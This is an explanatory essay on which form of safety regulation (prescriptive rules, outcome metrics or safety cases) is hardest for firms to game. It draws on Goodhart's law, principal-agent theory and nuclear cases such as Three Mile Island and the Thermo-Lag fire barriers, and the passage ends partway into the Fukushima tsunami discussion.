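# Prescriptive rules, outcome metrics and safety cases: which form of safety regulation is hardest to game

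## Three ways to regulate a dangerous technology

Safety regulation requires firms that operate hazardous technology to limit the risk to workers and the public. It comes in three main forms. A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment, step or limit that a firm must adopt. An outcome metric is a measured result, such as an accident rate or a test score, that a firm must achieve or that a regulator uses to judge it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators of nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation have decades of experience with these forms, and governments and AI companies have begun to apply them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

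The differences are easiest to see on a single hazard. Suppose that a machine has a fuel line running close to a pipe hot enough to set fuel alight, so that a leak at the wrong joint could start a fire. A regulator could write the requirement in any of these ways (the figures are invented):

- As a prescriptive rule: keep every fuel line at least 50 mm from any pipe hotter than 200 °C, and replace the seals on its joints every five years.
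- As an outcome metric: have no more than one fuel leak per 100,000 hours of running.
- As a safety case: show, with evidence, that the risk of a fire at this pipe is low enough for this machine in the service it will see, and keep the argument up to date.

An inspector enforcing the prescriptive rule needs a ruler and the maintenance log. To enforce the outcome metric, the inspector counts leaks or, more likely, checks the count kept by the operator, the firm or body that runs the machine. For the safety case, the inspector has to read an argument and decide whether it is sound.

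The three forms also define a breach differently. A 40 mm gap breaks the prescriptive rule even if the line never leaks, while a firm with a 50 mm gap and fresh seals has complied even if the machine catches fire. Under the outcome metric, the firm may put the line anywhere as long as it doesn't have too many leaks. Under the safety case, it may also put the line anywhere if it can explain why the result is safe. A fire would not by itself prove a breach under this form, but it would give the regulator a strong reason to re-examine the firm's argument.

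The form of a regulation does not determine how safe the technology has to be. The US National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018, Special Report 324) points out that a regulator may want to cut a risk by 50 per cent or by 90 per cent, and can pursue either target by requiring a particular technology or by setting a performance standard. It finds no reason to believe that one design is inherently better at delivering the chosen reduction. The forms differ more in what the regulator has to check, and so in how a firm might pass the check without lowering the risk.

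### Means or ends, one cause or the whole risk

The US pipeline safety regulator asked the committee to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" regulation. After hearing from regulators, companies and unions in several industries and countries, the committee decided that neither term was suitable. People described the same regulation as risk-based, goal-based, principle-based, management-based or performance-based.

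Most members had taken "performance-based" to mean that the law sets a result and lets the firm choose the method. For example, a power station must keep its sulphur emissions under a limit, but may do so by burning cleaner coal or installing scrubbers. The pipeline regulator used the same term for its "integrity management" rules, which many members assumed at the start of the study also demanded results. Those rules require a company to run a programme for finding and repairing defects in its pipes, but set no safety result.

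The meaning of "prescriptive" also varied. Some speakers applied it to anything that left a firm little choice, including an emissions limit that only one technology could meet. They were right about the practical effect, since an ends-based rule offers no more flexibility than a means-based one when a firm can reach the required end in only one way, as Coglianese (2019) noted in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a committee member's slides presenting the committee's findings. The committee almost always heard substitutes for "prescriptive", such as "one-size-fits-all", used as criticism, and it presumed that a reform has better prospects when its backers call it performance-based.

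The committee replaced the labels with two distinctions. A regulation can require an action (a means) or a result (an end). It can also aim at one contributor to the risk (micro) or at the overall risk that made the government step in (macro). US car safety rules are micro because separate standards cover lighting, braking, stability and occupant protection, each aimed at one contributor to road deaths. US fuel-economy rules are macro because they set an average for a maker's whole fleet and leave weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the maker. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of regulation.

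| | Means: the firm must take an action | Ends: the firm must reach or avoid a result |
|---|---|---|
| Micro: one contributor to risk | Micro-means, often labelled "prescriptive". Install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at a set interval. | Micro-ends, often labelled "performance-based". Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level; show that everyone can leave a building within a set time. |
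| Macro: overall risk | Macro-means, often labelled "management-based". Analyse threats and risks; set up and run a safety management programme. | Macro-ends, usually general duties and liability. Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident. |

Prescriptive rules, in the sense used here, are micro-means regulations. Outcome metrics are ends regulations, and whether they are micro or macro depends on what the regulator measures. The leak rate in the example is micro-ends, because a leak is one step on the way to a fire, while a cap on deaths would be macro-ends. Most macro-ends regulations in force have no numerical limit and instead impose general duties, like the US requirement that employers keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, or liability for damage such as an oil spill. Their penalties mostly come after the harm.

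### Management duties and the place of the safety case

Management-based regulation requires a firm to set up and follow internal processes for finding and controlling its own risks. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the US offshore regulator, now the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, issued such a rule, on Safety and Environmental Management Systems. An operator must carry out a formal hazards analysis, keep written procedures for operations and for managing change, train staff, investigate incidents, and have an accredited outside auditor check the programme.

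The rule lets the operator decide what its hazards are and what to do about them, but it still prescribes means. It sets no accident rate or level of risk, and a firm must run a management system even if it thinks another approach would be safer. As the National Academies described the rationale, catastrophic risks often arise from interactions specific to one firm or site, which a regulator cannot know in advance and so cannot write rules against. The law therefore requires the firm to look for them. The presumption is that steady attention to such risks makes disasters less likely, even where nobody can demonstrate the reduction from the data.

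Britain's offshore rules, which Parliament adopted after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, require a separate safety case for each installation. In it the operator or owner, called the "duty holder", describes the installation and its surroundings, its management system, the major hazards and how they were assessed, and the measures that control them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, must accept the case, and the duty holder must review it thoroughly every five years or when something significant changes, such as the ownership. Industry and government representatives told the committee that most safety cases run to several hundred pages, largely because of their technical appendices.

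Safety cases draw on two ideas from British law. Goal-setting law states the result an operator must achieve and lets the operator decide how. "As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, means that an operator must keep reducing a risk until it can show that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The committee's list of common labels places safety case regulation only under macro-means. There is a good argument for this, since the regulations require analysis, planning and adherence to the plan, and an operator complies if it can demonstrate the quality of that work and carries it out. An incident, or even a series of them, does not in itself violate the regulations, though it may prompt the regulator to ask whether the operator's risk management was ever rigorous.

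Still, a safety case differs from a plain duty to have a management system. An operator could satisfy the US offshore rule by having all the required elements in working order, without ever claiming that the platform is safe enough. The British duty holder has to make that claim for its own installation, against the ALARP standard, and persuade HSE of it. The safety case therefore fits no single category in the table, because the firm chooses the detailed means, the law prescribes the analysis, and the firm must argue in advance that it will achieve the required end. It also differs from an outcome metric, since no measurement settles whether the operator has met the standard. The regulator has to judge the argument, whereas under the other forms it can use a ruler or count leaks.

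### Which form dominates where

The table below names the form that carries most of the weight in each sector, with the other ingredients beside it.

| Sector and country | Dominant form | Also present |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Prescriptive rules | An optional, less prescriptive licensing route since April 2026 |
| Nuclear power, UK | Safety case, required under the site licence | Legal dose limits; numerical risk targets that guide the regulator's assessment |
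| Offshore oil and gas, US | Prescriptive rules | A management-system rule; strict liability for oil spills |
| Offshore oil and gas, UK | Safety case for each installation | Goal-setting regulations with detailed codes of practice |
| Offshore oil and gas, Norway | Goal-setting rules, with an application that resembles a safety case | Detailed rules; industry standards named in guidance |
| Civil aircraft design, US and EU | Prescriptive rules in airworthiness codes | Pass-or-fail tests; limits on the probability of failures |
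| Military aircraft, UK | Safety case | Design standards and certification |

None of the regimes in these rows relies mainly on outcome metrics. All of them use some, but the disasters these regimes are meant to prevent are too rare to be a useful yearly measure of safety. The National Academies also doubted that data on near misses and other precursor events track major accidents closely enough to support enforceable limits.

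US nuclear regulation is the entry most likely to change. The main body of reactor licensing rules, Part 50, dates from 1956, and a second route, Part 52, from 1989. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) acknowledged in March 2026 that Part 50 had developed around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, and that developers of other designs had needed exemptions from requirements that did not fit them. It therefore created Part 53, which is open to any type of reactor and allows more flexibility in design and operation based on risk analyses. The rule took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 is voluntary, and the older routes remain available. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) interpreted Part 53's official description, "performance-based",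 as meaning less prescriptive than those routes. On the committee's reasoning, that label needs checking rule by rule, since the applicant's greater freedom could come from a measured outcome, a duty to analyse risk, or both. Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States is licensed under Part 50 or Part 52, so prescriptive rules still dominate.

An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and in July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought it might be the most consequential in a generation. Depending on the final text, it could shift the balance between prescriptive rules, outcome metrics and safety cases. Two rules that the NRC finalised in the autumn affect that balance less, because they change the evidence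 and timetable for licensing but not the requirements a reactor must meet. The first, from October, lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from reactor demonstration programmes of the Energy Department and the Defense Department (now styled the Department of War). Some commenters worried that this would weaken independent evaluation, and the NRC replied that the underlying requirements and its own independent reviews stay in place (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*). The second, published on 3 November, sets deadlines and simplified tracks for contested licensing hearings (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

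Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches a standard set of conditions to every site licence, one of which requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The regulator's published assessment principles give its inspectors guidance on what a good case should contain.

The American and European airworthiness codes for large airliners combine elements of all three forms. They set a minimum size for emergency exits, which is a micro-means rule. They also require the manufacturer to show that a full cabin can be evacuated within 90 seconds with half the exits out of use, which is a micro-ends rule. For aircraft systems, they require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from any single fault, which a manufacturer can show only by analysis. This last requirement comes close to a small safety case, though the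 code sets what the manufacturer must show and much of the accepted method. British military regulators require an explicit safety case for the aircraft in its actual service, in addition to design certification.

The National Academies' 2018 account of offshore regulation shows the blending of goals and prescriptive rules most clearly. A British regulation says that an installation must have equipment for safe evacuation. HSE's code of practice adds that in most cases this means enclosed, motor-propelled survival craft with places for 150 per cent of the people on board, unless the operator can justify another standard. An operator who follows the code counts as complying with the regulation, so although the law sets a goal, most operators in practice have a number to meet. Norway's rules similarly require a gas release system that prevents a dangerous situation from escalating, and guidance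 from its offshore regulator (since 2024 the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority) points to the industry standards that will satisfy them. American offshore rules are detailed, but they also include a general command to drill safely and protect life and property.

In *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a paper for the British government, Decker (2018) found the same in other fields. Pure versions of either approach are rare, because regulators attach guidelines and "safe harbours" to their goals, and qualifications and exceptions to their rules. Coglianese reported that regulators in every regime the committee studied used all the design types, and that the North Sea countries had about as dense a body of rules as the United States, despite their different emphases. Knowing the country where an accident happened is therefore not enough to say which form of regulation failed,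 since a British platform can burn because of a detailed rule that its owner followed exactly, and an American one because of a management programme that existed mainly on paper.

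## What it means to game a safety requirement

An operator games a safety requirement when it satisfies the requirement without lowering the risk the requirement exists to lower. Operators can do this under a prescriptive rule, an outcome metric or a safety case, so comparing the three forms requires some measure of how often gaming succeeds. The most useful measure is the share of passing installations that are still dangerous. The smaller that share stays once operators have learned how the check works, the better the requirement resists gaming.

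### Counting the dangerous installations that pass

In another invented example, 100 installations are checked. Twenty are dangerous, meaning that their risk of a major accident (a rare event with many deaths or very large damage) is higher than the law tolerates. Of the 80 safe installations, 72 pass. If 14 of the dangerous ones also pass, 16 per cent of the 86 that pass are dangerous, which is only a little better than the 20 per cent there would be with no check. If just 2 dangerous ones pass, the share falls below 3 per cent of 74.

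In general, if a fraction *p* of all installations is dangerous, and a fraction *D* of the dangerous ones and *S* of the safe ones pass, then:

dangerous share of passes = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*S*)

In the example *p* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.9, while *D* is 0.7 for the weak check and 0.1 for the strong one. The result depends on the industry as well as on the check. If only 5 installations in 100 were dangerous, the share of dangerous installations among those that pass the weak check would be only about 4 per cent, even though most of the dangerous ones still pass. A fair comparison of regulatory forms therefore has to assume the same installations for each. It also has to take *S* into account, because a regulator could reduce the share to zero by refusing everybody.

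Gaming appears as a rise in *D* over time. Suppose that 2 dangerous installations pass in the first year, that operators then learn what the inspectors look at, and that 14 pass a few years later. The regulator sees total passes rise from 74 to 86 and may well report this as progress. The pass rate would be the same if 12 operators had repaired their installations instead, but then only 2 of the 86 that passed would be dangerous.

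Calculating the share requires a way to identify dangerous installations that does not rely on the check itself. One way is independent review by people who neither wrote the operator's claims nor gain from their acceptance. Accidents also reveal dangerous installations, but very slowly. If each of the 14 dangerous installations had a 1-in-500 chance of a major accident every year, the regulator would wait about 36 years on average for the first. In practice, nobody knows the share very precisely, and the evidence for it comes from inquiries, re-inspections and knowledge of how operators pass the check.

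### Five routes to a pass

The fuel line near a hot pipe from the previous section shows how an operator can pass without lowering the risk:

- Leaving a hazard outside the requirement: the rule covers fuel lines, so the operator runs an equally flammable hydraulic line right beside the hot pipe.
- Placing oneself just under a threshold: the rule applies to pipes hotter than 200 °C, so the operator sets the pipe to run at 198 °C.
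- Choosing favourable evidence: the operator commissions four analyses of the fire risk and puts the most reassuring one in its safety case.
- Moving risk to where nobody measures: the operator shifts the worst joints to a contractor's pump, whose leaks don't enter the count.
- Falsifying: the maintenance log shows new seals, but the old ones are still on the joints.

Only falsifying necessarily involves a false statement, and an inspector can catch it by comparing the log with the seals. Checking the records for accuracy does little to expose the other routes, because every entry may be true. The inspector has to know enough about the hazard to notice what is missing.

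Real cases often combine several ways of gaming a requirement. The National Academies cite a study of US risk management plans for hazardous chemicals, in which some smaller firms stored chemicals off-site to fall technically below the threshold for regulation. This raised the risk, because some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage. In the same report, the National Academies mention firms that manipulate or invent data, a problem that arises when those being assessed also collect the data. They suggest that regulators track some metrics outside the standard, since a firm working only on the required figure may neglect the others.

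Hospitals are a cruder example of moving risk out of the measured area. The Adam Smith Institute's *Explaining Goodhart's Law*, a think-tank blog post and so weak evidence, describes patients waiting in ambulances when British emergency rooms had a waiting-time target. Time spent outside may matter just as much medically, but it doesn't count towards a target when timing starts at the door.

Regulators themselves can create these routes to gaming. The National Academies warn of the "streetlight effect", named after the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamppost because that is where the light is. A regulator may set targets for whatever is easy to measure, even if it contributes little to the risk of a disaster. Operators then have a legitimate reason to concentrate on those targets.

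### Good faith, luck and useful disobedience

Some dangerous installations pass without any gaming, and some safe ones fail. Three imaginary operators of the fuel-line machine show where the boundaries lie.

Anna keeps every line 50 mm from the hot pipe and replaces the seals on time, but she does not know that vibration is slowly cracking the lines between the joints. Her machine is dangerous, but the fault is in the rule. She has not gamed anything, because she did what the regulator believed would lower the risk, and it did lower the part of the risk that the rule addresses. The presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a similar concern. According to Decker, it concluded that regulation had created "rule-following automatons" and that staff training gave too little emphasis to the principles of reactor safety.

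Ben works under the outcome metric, which allows one leak per 100,000 hours. The true leak rate of his joints is three times the limit. If leaks occur independently, he still has about a 20 per cent chance of passing over 100,000 hours. Over 300,000 hours, with three leaks allowed, his chance falls to about 2 per cent. More data makes a lucky pass less likely, but it doesn't prevent gaming. If Ben had moved his bad joints to the contractor's pump, he would pass however long the regulator counted.

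Carla's gap is only 40 mm, which breaks the rule, but she has put the fuel line inside a second steel pipe that would catch any leak. Her machine is safer than one that just complies. Hers is one of the 8 safe installations that fail in the example above, and if the inspector makes her replace the double pipe with a bare line at 50 mm, enforcement will increase the risk. Some regulators avoid this with an equivalency provision, which lets a firm substitute another measure if it achieves the same result. The National Academies point out that somebody then has to assess the equivalence, which can be costly in a large industry with many requests. The provision also gives an operator with a worse idea than Carla's a new way to pass.

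Whether intent matters depends on what the regulator is deciding. It should not matter when the regulator decides whether a machine may keep running. Anna's machine and a machine with falsified records can cause the same fire, and the measure of resistance to gaming counts both. A regulator that waited for proof of bad faith would leave people exposed in the meantime, and proof is hard to get because few firms write down that they intend to pass without reducing the risk.

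Intent matters much more for what happens next. If the regulator tells Anna about the cracks, she will probably fix them, and the regulator can extend the rule to cover vibration. An operator that deliberately moved its joints out of the count will look for another gap when the regulator closes that one. Once an operator has forged a maintenance log, the regulator also has reason to doubt everything else the operator has submitted. This is especially damaging under a safety case, where most of the evidence comes from the operator.

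Some cases fall between good faith and a plan to deceive. An operator's engineers might each choose the cheapest option that passes, without anyone deciding to leave the risk unchanged. This still counts as gaming under the definition used here, which depends on how the operator passes, not on anyone's state of mind.

### Paper safety

Paper safety is the documentation of a system as safe when it is not, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. It overlaps with gaming but is not the same. A firm can game a threshold by moving its chemicals off-site without writing anything misleading. Conversely, an engineer may mistakenly write that a hot pipe is insulated because a drawing shows insulation, and every later reader may rely on that sentence. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is a well-known example of paper safety.

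According to a National Academies committee, people in the offshore industry use "pencil-whipping" to mean extensively documenting a management system when the documents may have little relation to practice. The committee found that duties to plan and manage appear to reduce risk in some settings, but that research suggests the effect is hard to sustain because planning becomes a paperwork exercise for at least some firms. It suggested that a new duty makes managers think about problems they had ignored, but that ongoing diligence is harder to ensure once they have solved the easy ones.

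Paper safety can therefore develop around documents that were accurate when written, as the plant changes, people leave, and nobody updates the text. This is hard for a regulator to spot, since a well-written old document reads much like a current one.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two laws from the 1970s describe what happens to a measure when people have a reason to influence it. In one, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about the evaluation of public programmes, argued that the more a quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor.

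Campbell illustrates both halves of the law with police "clearance rates", the proportion of crimes solved. Police under pressure to raise the rate could record complaints only after solving them, which makes the indicator inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he had not committed, which undermines the justice that the indicator was supposed to track. Campbell took this evidence seriously but acknowledged that it was mostly anecdotal.

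The economist Charles Goodhart, who had worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England, reached a similar idea. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) examines the troubles that followed Britain's 1971 change in its approach to monetary management. Central banks had chosen to target the measures of money that had the most stable relationship with national income, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the chosen measures. Goodhart's law is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

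In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a humorous, throwaway line from a 1975 conference in Sydney, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that the authority that set a target often wants to show that it has been met, so it may go easy on manipulation it has noticed. In the example of the 100 installations, both the operators and the regulator would then prefer not to look closely at the rise from 74 passes to 86.

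The most quoted version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It is stronger than Goodhart's own version, which describes only a tendency. The milder claim seems better supported. Bownds (2023) reposted the abstract of a paper that treats Campbell's and Goodhart's laws as cases of one mechanism, "proxy failure", and notes that the failure is often only partial. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes formal work that separates cases where pursuing a proxy helps with the real goal from cases where it does harm. A leak count can lose some of its value when it becomes a target and still be useful.

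Goodhart's law applies to prescriptive rules and safety cases as well as to metrics, and it can take effect even when no one cheats. Suppose machines with 50 mm gaps have had fewer fires, partly because the firms that left wide gaps were also careful in other ways. Once the regulator requires the gap, careless firms will have it too, and it will no longer be much evidence that a firm is careful. The same could happen to hazard analyses if the first firms to write them did so because they were already worried about hazards.

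Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) modelled the idea in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. A statistician publishes a formula that scores people on several indicators, and each person can inflate an indicator at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the inflation, the best amount of inflation equals the indicator's weight divided by a measure of how costly the indicator is to manipulate. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the inflation and quadruples the false gain in the score, since twice the inflation counts at twice the weight. Splitting a given weight equally between two indicators that are equally costly to manipulate halves the false gain. This gives some support to the advice to watch several metrics, and it suggests that a regulator can reduce gaming by giving a measure less weight or making it more costly to fake.

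In the model, a statistician who knows what manipulation costs can work out how much everyone will inflate their data and subtract it. Her predictions are then as good as if the data were clean, but people still bear the cost of manipulation, because anyone who stopped alone would get a worse score. A safety regulator would struggle to make this correction because it rarely knows the cost of gaming, which also differs between firms. Hennessy and Goodhart mention related work in which such differences make it impossible to remove the bias entirely.

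### Effort moves to what can be measured

An operator can report an accurate number and still let the wider risk grow, because work on the number takes people away from other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard economic account of this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

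In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and an hour spent on one makes an hour on the other harder. The employer can measure only one of the tasks. If attention can move freely between them, any reward for the measured task, however small, leads the worker to spend all their time on it.

Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worth nothing if those are missing entirely. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. With fixed pay, the builder will do a comfortable amount of work and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks, but a bonus for speed would lead the builder to put all of it into speed.

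A regulator that judges operators on one measured result is in a similar position to the homeowner, because an operator can have a low injury rate and a high risk of explosion. Applied to safety, the result implies that a strong outcome metric for part of the risk can be worse than no metric. How far this applies depends on the assumptions. The builder does some decent work without a bonus, so operators must likewise have their own reasons to prevent disasters, such as avoiding the loss of the plant. The unmeasured task must also be essential and impossible to measure, but a regulator usually has at least some evidence about major hazards.

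The assumption most open to dispute is that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the case for rewarding the measured task becomes stronger. Fixing small fuel leaks may well teach a maintenance crew things that help it prevent a large fire, in which case a target for reducing leaks would also reduce the risk of large fires. Teaching the same crew to hold the handrail probably wouldn't help it prevent a fire. Someone who knows the plant has to judge which of these examples a proposed metric resembles, because the model can't be used to determine that.

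Their paper suggests two remedies besides weakening the reward. An employer can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, so that rewards for the first set do not draw effort away from the second. An operator could apply this by giving major hazards to a team whose pay does not depend on output. Employers can also restrict what workers do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that they rely heavily on such restrictions where performance is hard to assess. This is a good argument for prescriptive rules in industries where disasters are too rare to be a useful measure of safety. The argument is weaker if inspectors check only the listed items, because an operator has a limited number of engineers and they will work on those items first.

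## How prescriptive rules are met while risk stays high

Prescriptive rules are hard to game on the points they cover. If the law requires a particular valve, an inspector, a union representative or a new employee can see whether it is there, and the operator gains nothing by arguing that its plant is special.

Checks of this kind are also quick. The US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities when the National Academies studied it, and they made more than 20,000 inspections a year, or roughly 160 each. They could work at that pace because they followed a standard checklist and often visited several facilities in one day. The US pipeline regulator relies on state agencies to inspect many systems, and the agencies' staff are more used to checklists than to auditing a management programme.

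A uniform rule also helps small firms. When the pipeline regulator extended its integrity management rules to local gas networks, hundreds of small utilities came under them. Many complained that they had too few engineers to design a risk programme, and they preferred rules that specified exactly what to do. A clear rule removes one cause of paper safety, because a firm that can't work out what the law requires may well write documents instead of reducing risk.

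This protection covers only the hazards on the checklist. Suppose that, of the 20 dangerous installations in the invented 100, 12 are dangerous because of a hazard on the checklist and 8 because of something else. Inspectors catch 11 of the 12. They have no reason to treat the other 8 differently from safe installations, 90 per cent of which pass, so about 7 of the 8 pass too. In total, 8 dangerous installations and 72 safe ones pass, so 10 per cent of those that pass are dangerous. Perfect enforcement of the checklist would catch only one more dangerous installation.

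Risk can stay high even when an operator complies, for three main reasons. Nobody may have written a rule for the hazard, as when vibration cracks the fuel line between its joints. The operator may meet the wording with something that does not work, such as a seal that has the right label but fails when hot. Or the regulator may have based a limit, like the 200 °C in the fuel-line rule, on knowledge that later turns out to be wrong. Nuclear power has a well-documented case of each.

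### Three Mile Island and the small leak

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light only showed whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. Another instrument suggested that the system had plenty of water, and the operators had been trained not to overfill it, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half of the core melted.

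The presidential commission that investigated the accident was led by the mathematician John Kemeny. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, it concluded that the operators' training programme met NRC regulations, but it called those standards "shallow" and inadequate for responding to the accident. Like Anna with her cracked fuel lines, the company, Metropolitan Edison, had done what the regulator believed would be enough.

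Regulators and designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, assuming that a plant able to survive the worst accident could also survive smaller ones. But a large break develops within seconds and automatic equipment responds to it, whereas a small leak gives people time to intervene and make things worse. In September 1977, the kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling before they found the leak. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but these did not reach Three Mile Island in time. Offshore drilling had a comparable gap in 2010, when no US rule required the well pressure test that the crew of the Deepwater Horizon misread.

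More broadly, Kemeny's commission thought the regulations had become so voluminous and complex that complying with them took immense effort, and that the industry had come to equate compliance with safety. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort moves to the tasks that somebody checks. However, the commission was judging attitudes from one accident and could not measure whether a plant with fewer and simpler rules would have been safer. The company had not followed every rule either, and the NRC proposed fining it $155,000, the legal maximum, for safety violations at the plant.

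### Thermo-Lag and the one-hour barrier

In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some cables. The fire damaged several safety systems. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with a rule to protect the cables needed to shut a reactor down safely. According to the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, the rule called for barriers that would withstand fire for one hour in areas with fire detectors and sprinklers, and three hours in areas without them.

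Testers rated a barrier by wrapping it around a tray of cables, heating it in a furnace at a prescribed rate and measuring how long the inside stayed below 325 °F (163 °C). An inspector at a plant could see that the cables were wrapped, but not whether the wrapping would last an hour. To judge that, the inspector had to rely on a test that somebody else had done, often years before.

The most common wrapping was Thermo-Lag, made by Thermal Science, Inc. According to the NRC's *EA-95-009* (1999), an order imposing a fine on the company, Thermal Science wrote its own test reports on the stationery of another firm, Industrial Testing Laboratories, so that they looked independent. The laboratory had only watched the data being collected and checked the furnace temperatures. The NRC also found that in most of the tests it had received, Thermal Science had not installed the barrier as its own manual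 instructed.

The company denied all nine violations. The Inspector General had concluded in 1992 that NRC staff had accepted falsified results, but a federal jury acquitted the company and its president of criminal charges in 1995. The NRC's *Thermal Science Agrees to $300,000 Settlement with Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999) announced the payment that ended the dispute. The original fine was $900,000.

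The physical evidence against the barrier holds regardless of who wrote the reports. NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-47* (1991) described a three-hour test in October 1989, commissioned by a utility, in which a Thermo-Lag barrier failed. In June 1992 another utility, Texas Utilities, tested one-hour barriers for its Comanche Peak plant, using ordinary stock and the plant's own staff and procedures. NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-46* (1992) reported that the results varied with the shape of the item protected. A 12-inch cable tray stayed within the limit. On a 30-inch tray, the bottom panel began to sag after 17 minutes, parts of the inside exceeded the limit after 25 minutes, and after 41 minutes a joint came fully apart and the circuits failed.

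All the conduits tested, the metal pipes that carry cables, met the criterion of the plant's insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, because the cables could still carry current. But the smaller conduits became too hot, and the cables inside charred and blistered. These conduits failed NRC standards, which required the cables to be free of fire damage. An operator who could choose the criterion could therefore meet a one-hour rule with a weaker barrier.

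Most operators bought Thermo-Lag from a supplier that said it had the required fire rating. The record contains no evidence that they intended to cheat, but they had a duty to look further. An NRC review team called the product's fire ratings "indeterminate" and found that some operators had not adequately checked whether the tests behind their licences were valid or matched what they had installed. Once the problem was known, plants took compensatory measures, such as the fire patrols that Texas Utilities started at Comanche Peak. NRC staff considered these measures adequate for the near term and therefore saw no immediate threat to the public.

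### Hemyc

A second fire barrier, Hemyc, also stayed in use for years after a test cast doubt on it, according to the Inspector General's timeline. No one alleged that reports on Hemyc had been forged.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1983 | The NRC approves Hemyc as a one-hour barrier at the Waterford plant, relying on a 1982 test in Spain. |
| September 1993 | A federal laboratory tests a small sample, which lasts 23 minutes. |
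| February 1995 | NRC staff report to the agency's commissioners that early reviews of such tests have found no problems like Thermo-Lag's. |
| November 1999 | Inspectors at the Shearon Harris plant question the manufacturer's tests. |
| August 2000 | NRC reviewers find the 1982 test inconclusive. |
| August 2001 | The industry's trade body replies that plants comply, because the NRC accepted the tests. |
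| March 2005 | In a larger test for the NRC, Hemyc exceeds the temperature limit after 13 to 42 minutes, depending on the place measured. |
| April 2006 | The NRC asks operators to resolve the problem. |

The 1993 test was too small to settle the matter, but an NRC engineer and a senior manager agreed that it should have led to more testing. The Inspector General found no record that anyone followed up on the test or told the plants about it. The engineer did not look at the manufacturer's original reports until 2005, and said they did not "pass the smell test". In some of them, parts of the sample grew cooler as the furnace heated up.

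The trade body's 2001 reply shows how a doubtful finding of compliance can last so long. The rule concerned how long a barrier would survive a fire, but the industry defended its compliance by citing the NRC's earlier decision. To reopen an approval, a regulator has to show that its own staff made a mistake, and it may also have to pay for the test. A manager told the Inspector General that arguments over who would pay for the testing had complicated the work.

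Fifteen reactors, about 15 per cent of the US fleet, still had Hemyc when the Inspector General reported. Some operators planned to replace it and others asked for exemptions from the fire rules. The NRC had not scheduled any inspections to check their claims. The industry had argued that Hemyc was safe enough given the overall risk, even if it fell short of the requirement. This may be true where there is little to burn, but the argument belongs in a safety case, and nobody had made it when the NRC first approved the barrier.

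### The tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

When a nuclear plant is licensed, the regulator and the operator agree on a design basis, the set of extreme conditions that the plant must withstand. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained its first licence for Fukushima Daiichi in 1966 with a design-basis tsunami of 3.1 metres above the local sea-level datum. The figure came from the highest water level recorded at Onahama, a port to the south, during a 1960 tsunami from Chile. The port's records covered only a few years.

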